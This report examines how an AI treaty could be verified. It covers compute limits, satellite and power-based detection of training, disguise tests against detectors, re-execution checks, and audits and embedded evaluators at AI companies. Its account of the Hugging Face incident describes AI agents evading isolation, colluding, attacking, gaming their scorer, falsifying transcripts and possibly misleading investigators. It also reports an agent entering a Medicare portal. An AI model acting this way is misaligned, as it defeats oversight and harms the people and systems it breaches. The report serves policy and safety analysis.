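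Limiting the data inspectors receive would protect secrets but leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the treaty could use to demand more intrusive checks. An article in War on the Rocks proposes "filterability" as a remedy, which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

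Several of the designs already partly limit what inspectors learn. Inspectors who check cables between groups of chips don't need to see the code, and a trusted data centre would report only whether the results matched. The draft superintelligence treaty allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. But it also requires its technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. Each government could then judge compliance for itself, but it could also use the information to infer what its rival wants to keep secret.

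### The shrinking amount of compute

A treaty that limits compute is based on the assumption that dangerous models need a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. Engineers have also reduced the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, but much more slowly.

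Better inspection cannot solve this problem, because inspectors could correctly report that every training run was within the limit while the models became more dangerous. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

Scher and colleagues respond by setting the limit low, letting the technical body change it, and restricting research into more efficient training. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that interviews and auditors inside selected organisations could cover many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers might also develop a new approach, and the paper admits that such a project would be harder to detect and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A government would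 have to accept foreign checks on what its scientists study, which goes well beyond counting chips.

### Models that anyone can copy

Inspectors who watched an operator delete an AI model could not know whether someone had kept a copy, whereas inspectors who watched the Soviet Union destroy a missile could know that it was gone. A model's weights are a computer file, and a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive.

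Scher and Thiergart propose securing a model's weights so that they cannot leave a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a new model if security were good from the start. It cannot work for models whose developers have published the weights, because people around the world have already downloaded them.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models. Their draft instead limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP, since they believe large changes still require many chips. They also argue for stopping before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because governments would otherwise have to monitor everyone who used it. The draft therefore offers little protection against a dangerous model that has already escaped.

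### Whether the leader would want to give warning

New START worked partly because neither the United States nor Russia could gain much by adding a few warheads. AI may be different if the first country to build a very powerful system could keep its lead permanently. War on the Rocks points out that a country expecting such a lead would have no reason to warn its rival about its training runs, though the rival would welcome the warning.

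Suppose a permanent lead is worth 100 to the leading country, and secrecy raises its chance of getting one by 10 percentage points. Secrecy is then worth 10. If an agreement would prevent losses worth 15 on average by warning the country of its rival's advances, the country should agree. But if secrecy raised the chance by 20 points, it would be worth 20, and the country should refuse however well the verification worked.

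Scher and colleagues reply that being first is worth nothing if the system kills everyone. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which suggests the lead is small. But a government that expected AI to speed up AI development might think a six-month lead was enough.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on technology for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports no clear consensus on how much a well-tested verification system would change governments' decisions.

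Governments might decide to limit AI before a system for verifying the limits is ready, just as the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty before all its monitoring equipment was working. If the United States and China made a similar decision now, they would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and checks on cables, and accept the resulting loss of secrecy.

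## Tests of technical tools for monitoring AI computing

Since 2025, researchers have built and tested several of the tools that an AI agreement would need. They have estimated the size of data centres from satellite images, detected training from the current a chip draws, and repeated parts of a declared calculation to check the declaration. Many of the results are good, but most come from a few chips, small models or simulations. Researchers who built a detector usually also designed the disguises used to test it.

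### Finding and measuring data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute maintains its public database of AI data centres. Analysts start with news reports, company announcements and older databases. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

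Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment shows how much power they can draw. The analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the power available for computing, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Finally, they work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and how many of them that power could run.

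At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips.

Epoch AI has been able to check its model's estimates against a known cooling capacity only twice, and both were almost exactly right. When compared with other reference figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference. The analysts had adjusted the model using these same comparisons, so it may be less accurate at new sites. They expect 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If they estimate 100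 MW, the true figure should usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Their estimates of the number of chips are even less certain.

The bigger gap is that the database covers only part of the world's AI compute. It had 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December it covered an estimated 46 per cent of AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, so between 21 and 70 per cent may be at sites the analysts have not listed. The analysts do not need access to the sites, but they rely heavily on permits and announcements, which a government hiding a data centre would not publish. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly treats satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring an agreement.

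Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 1,000 H100s draw about 1 MW, as do thousands of ordinary data centres and many large hospitals, hotels and cold stores. It concludes that nothing about such a site's power use would reveal it from outside. Yet a site of that size would be large enough to break the draft superintelligence treaty. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses machine learning to pick out likely AI data centres from public records of their power, cooling and size, but describes the result as a screen, not a definite classification.

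### Location checks and signed records

A location check based on reply time gives only a chip's maximum distance from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and are delayed at switches, so the chip is probably much closer than that maximum. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay. Inspectors can narrow the area by using servers in several places.

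Signed records use the same secret key that identifies the chip in a location check. When the chip starts, its hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs that fingerprint with the key. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. Nvidia already sells chips with similar security features, which companies use to protect their data in other people's data centres.

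The important question about these tools is how much time and money it would take to extract a signing key, because a signature is reliable only until someone does so. A detection rate would not be a very useful measure. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for "red teaming", in which experts try to break a system before anyone relies on it.

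*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that would not depend on a trusted key or on the chip's own sensors. It reports that changes in how quickly a chip completes small test calculations can indicate how heavily the chip is being used. This does not establish what the chip is doing.

### Telling training from other work

During training, a chip processes a batch of data, works out how each of the model's weights should change, and then updates them. When a model answers questions, only the first step occurs. The speed of the chip's memory limits the update, so power use drops briefly, and this dip helps to reveal training.

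Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips to detect AI training. These sensors report power, temperature and memory use once a second without slowing the work. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at a time. Their software caught 98.9 per cent of training and mistook 3.1 per cent of other work for training. If inspectors applied it once to 10,000 chips that were doing only permitted work, it would flag about 300 of them.

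The researchers also tried 20 kinds of disguise, each time testing the software on one it had not been trained on. It detected most of them, but its accuracy fell below 90 per cent on five and to 43 per cent on the hardest. The sensor readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the results depend on future hardware to prevent tampering.

An inspector can avoid that assumption by bringing a separate sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

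The researchers then recorded 680 examples of disguised training. The software caught at least 99 per cent of the examples for three of the four disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent, but this is a less independent test because they designed the rule with that disguise in mind. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The operator does not have to cooperate with the measurement, but somebody has to let the inspectors install the probe and make sure nobody interferes with it.

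Both of these detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested software that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson, also using one H200, recorded the chip while it generated answers, processed prompts and sat idle, then hid short bursts of training among declared work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, usually within about three seconds.

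The tool raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but the same rate across 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. The chip was also idle for all but 28 minutes of the test. The tool raised no false alarms while the chip was being used to answer questions, but with so little data the true rate during that use could be as high as six an hour.

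The method depends on accurate recordings of the declared work, much as a warhead comparison depends on a genuine reference warhead. If the recordings leave out one kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. Other faults in the recordings can make it miss hidden training without warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to confirm that the alarm still works. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training, since scientific calculations also set it off almost continuously.

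A single meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use the fact that chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Software can follow this rhythm even when its speed changes, if the meter takes at least two readings a second.

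The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the recordings. But over a whole day, the software caught at least 87 per cent of the training runs disguised this way, with one false alarm per 1,000 honest runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took about twice as much compute or more.

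Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated all the power readings. They tested whether software could find a pattern they had built into the simulation, and power use in a real building may be less regular. The software would also flag other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record all network traffic entering or leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work. The paper offers a design but no field test.

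All these detectors could become less useful as AI changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike, and that developers increasingly improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers. Even a detector that identified all training would miss improvements made this way.

### Repeating part of the declared work

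Inspectors can test a declaration directly by doing some of the work again. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a procedure for training:

1. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and publishes a digital fingerprint of them after each stage, so that nobody can alter them later.
2. The inspector picks a few short segments at random, after the developer has published the fingerprints.
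3. The inspector starts from the saved copy at the beginning of each segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy.

The results will differ slightly because of rounding, so the inspector allows a small tolerance. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

An inspector needs 22 checks for a 90 per cent chance of detection if a tenth of the segments are false, and about 230 if one in a hundred is false.

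Nguyen and colleagues combined these checks with a statistical comparison and tested the system on 2,700 honest and falsified runs, using models with at most 500,000 weights. It wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of the honest runs, depending on the type of model. Each set of repeated segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mainly because the inspector also trained a reference model. At that ratio, checking a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would itself break a treaty that banned such runs, so a practical version would have to rely on the repeated segments alone.

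Checking inference takes less computing than checking training. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each partly at random. Rounding differences can also change the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same question produced 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts, even with the random choice switched off.

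Their solution is for the operator and the inspector to use the same starting number for the random choices. The inspector runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks which token it would have chosen at each point. More than 98 per cent of tokens match when the operator has done what it declared. If the operator has substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model, 300 tokens are enough to tell it from the original almost perfectly. On one model, small changes in settings were harder to detect when the researchers allowed for different types of chip.

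The operator does no extra computing, and the inspector can check an answer faster than a model can write it. But the inspector needs the prompts, the answers and the model's weights. Cryptographic proofs could keep the weights secret, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead describes a method that repeats blocks of training or inference inside secure hardware. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses token checks to look for signs of model theft.

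An operator could pass all these checks while running hidden work on other chips, though power readings can help limit how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work could fit within the power use of declared work on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The energy needed for each operation varies so much that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because some kinds of calculation run faster than the declared kind.

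When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent. This is a great improvement, but if the same percentage applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days, or 10²⁶ in a little over six months. The combined measures might therefore be good enough for a treaty with a high FLOP limit but much too weak for one with a low limit.

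### Why there has been no full-scale test

| Check | Scale of the tests | What the operator must allow | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | 86 real sites, but few known capacities | Nothing, though published permits help | Images and analysts' time |
| Sensors built into chips | Up to 8 chips together | Readings protected from tampering | Secure hardware; no loss of speed |
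| Current probe | 1 chip | A probe inside the building | Equipment and a permanent guard on it |
| Meter on a building's supply | Simulation | A meter outside the operator's control | One meter for many chips |
| Repeating training | Models with up to 500,000 weights | Saved copies, data and code | More than training the model again |
| Repeating inference | Models including one with 30 billion weights | Prompts, answers and weights | Running the sample again |

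Seismologists could calibrate their instruments because governments set off nuclear explosions for their own purposes, and anyone with a seismometer could record them. Companies now carry out large training runs all the time, but the useful signals can be measured only inside their buildings. To calibrate monitoring tools on these runs, researchers would need both the measurements and the company's record of what each chip was doing, which could reveal how the company trains its models.

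Staging a training run just to test monitoring tools would be expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, renting 100,000 of them for 30 days would cost $144 million. The results would also go out of date, because new chips and training methods change the signal, whereas the rock under a nuclear test site stays the same.

A company could still volunteer a run it already planned to do for measurement, much as the United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure a nuclear test in 1988. This would show whether the rhythm in the simulations appears in a real building, but not whether inspectors could find a run that somebody was trying to hide.

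### What a blind trial would look like

A smaller trial could test that with two operators, each running 1,000 chips for 30 days. The operators should use different chips and software, so that a detector cannot succeed just by learning one operator's habits. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $2.9 million.

Before the trial, both operators would declare their normal work, and inspectors would witness the reference recordings and set their rules for raising an alarm. An independent referee would then secretly choose 15 days for each operator to add undeclared training. On some of the other days, the operators would run undeclared but harmless work, such as a weather model, to test whether inspectors could distinguish it from training. The operators would design their own disguises without telling the inspectors, who would record a verdict every day. The referee would not reveal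 what had happened until the end.

If the inspectors caught the training on all 30 days, and the days were independent of each other, they could be 95 per cent confident that their true detection rate was at least 90 per cent. If they raised no false alarms on the other 30 days, their true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 per cent a day. To show that it was below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 days without a false alarm. Days without training would be easier to arrange because they require only ordinary work.

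The referee should also record what the inspectors learned about each operator's models and methods, as the organisers of the 1967 weapons test recorded what classified information inspectors learned. A separate team should run each tool and give its verdict before seeing the other teams' verdicts. Using several tools together adds little if the same disguise defeats them all, and testing each tool separately in a laboratory cannot show whether that happens.

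## Audits, disclosure and outside evaluation of AI companies in practice

No government is publicly known to monitor AI companies with power meters or current probes. Companies publish accounts of their own safety work, and outsiders read these accounts, test models or, since autumn 2026, work inside the companies. These checks mostly resemble declarations, peer review and inspection by invitation. Many are voluntary, so the company often decides who may look and for how long.

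### What companies declare

The leading developers publish two main kinds of document. A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the developer would then add. A system card accompanies a new model and reports how it performed in tests. Both are declarations, because the company chooses most of the tests and describes the results itself.

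A declaration can reveal problems that outsiders would struggle to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic admitted in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. An outsider testing Anthropic's public Claude models would not have noticed the gap, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic found it and chose to report it.

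Some outside groups grade what AI companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. A failing grade carries no penalty, and banks do not respond to it as they do to the FATF's grey list.

The OECD runs a more standardised system for the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies started in 2023. Companies can answer a common questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Participation is voluntary and nobody inspects the companies, so the system resembles national reporting under the Paris Agreement but lacks its expert review.

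California made some disclosure compulsory in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is written to satisfy both Californian and European law.

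The California law lets the state punish companies for breaking their commitments, but the companies still write most of those commitments themselves. A cautious developer with a demanding framework could therefore break the law by doing something that a rival with a vaguer framework could do legally.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the commitments cover the kinds of decisions that led to the company's July 2026 security breach, including how to test and supervise an unreleased model.

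### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first to sign agreements with the institute and its American counterpart. This resembles an inspection that the host can refuse, because the institute needs the developer to give it the model.

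The European Union's experience in spring 2026 shows the drawback of voluntary access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that European Commission officials had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but had not obtained access to it. The British institute had already tested it. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its models.

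The European Commission could begin enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

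A company that receives a request has not been accused of wrongdoing, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities for this and that, in extreme cases, it can restrict or recall a model. A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

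The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are the closest existing parallel to IAEA safeguards, because officials can start with a company's documents, ask questions and then examine the model. But the Commission has not yet shown how well its staff can examine a model without the company's help.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is too slow to catch a training run in progress, but an auditor with good records could check whether a developer had followed its safety procedures throughout the year. The audits' value will therefore depend heavily on which records auditors can see and whether they can tell if those records are complete.

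### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

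Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

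Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work, although it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business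 with the companies they assess. METR is less exposed to this problem because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR (2026).

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in a process much like peer review, before it began working inside the company. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

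OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

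The other three have narrower tasks. METR is examining one large training run, Transluce has six weeks to assess some of OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

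Employees may also be reluctant to help outside evaluators if they fear dismissal. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

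Some evaluators test a company's defences directly. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses and, as in a trial inspection, could tell what the system had missed.

Even an evaluator with excellent access to a model can reach the wrong conclusion about it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

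### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking for ways to fool the software that scored their test.

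The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI. They told the company that their data were incomplete, and it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their set of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. To check how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

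This was a sensible check, but OpenAI had supplied both sets of records. There is no sign that it tried to mislead anyone, but the investigators could only request data, not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved. Inspectors had a similar problem in 1967, when they tested samples in American weapons laboratories using equipment that somebody else controlled. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the OpenAI transcripts.

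The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact any non-public information. The investigation did not cover what in training caused the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or what repairs the company planned. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's case for investigations that also examine causes and remedies, which could take weeks or months.

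METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. The investigators admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

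### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face investigators knew which incident to investigate, but Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it that one of the company's agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes the breach, which Australia made public. Until a government knows about an intrusion, it cannot look for stolen data or close the security gap the agent used.

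Disclosure laws elsewhere would not necessarily solve this problem. California's law requires companies to report to California, and it defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent quietly entered a foreign health portal might not qualify. Similarly, the EU requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to European authorities. An international agreement could require a company or its government to warn the affected country within a fixed number of hours.

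### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own reviewer and negotiate what the reviewer sees.

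The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. They are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and by the end of January 2027 they should have adopted minimum internal standards and their board committees should have met, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

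### The US–China incident channel

At a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The announcement did not define an incident or specify what the two governments would tell each other. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange advice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

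Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent as a possible trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare incident would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

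The channel provides for notification, as New START did for missile movements, but neither country has agreed to let the other check what it says about an AI incident.

### The checks compared

| Check | Closest method | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What the public sees | What may follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, system cards and Hiroshima reports | Declaration | No official reviewer | Published text | The same text | Criticism |
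| California's transparency law | Declaration | The state | Published documents and incident reports | Frameworks and reports on models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Inspection by invitation | The government, if the company agrees | Models the company provides | Selected findings | Advice to the company |
| European Commission | Inspection by right | The Commission | Documents and, if necessary, the model | Little so far | Fines, restrictions or recall |
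| METR at Anthropic | Peer review from inside | Anthropic | Most internal systems relevant to risk | Findings, with limited redactions | Publicity |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Peer review with a narrow scope | OpenAI | Material agreed for each project | Some findings, with redactions | Publicity |
| White House accord | Company audit | Each company | Not specified | Not specified | The board committee should have it fixed |
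| US–China channel | Notification | No reviewer | Whatever the other government sends | Not specified | Not specified |

### What domestic checks could supply to a treaty

These audits and disclosures do not let one state verify another's compliance. A Chinese official can read METR's opinion of Anthropic but cannot confirm that METR saw everything, and the opinion does not cover a secret government project elsewhere. An American reading a Chinese evaluator's report would face the same limits. The European Commission comes closer because it questions both American and Chinese companies, but it checks whether they comply with European law, not whether their governments are keeping their commitments.

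Domestic oversight could still handle much of the preparation for international verification, as it does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that already required AI developers to register large training runs, preserve logs and report incidents would have most of the information it needed for a declaration. Two governments that defined an incident or a training run differently would first need to reconcile their definitions.

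Evaluators are also learning which access they need and which secrets companies most want to protect. Anthropic's agreement with METR is already a kind of managed access, with closed categories and a right to object publicly to redactions. Treaty negotiators could borrow those terms, but foreign inspectors would also need a right to return without the company's invitation and a way to check that its records are complete.
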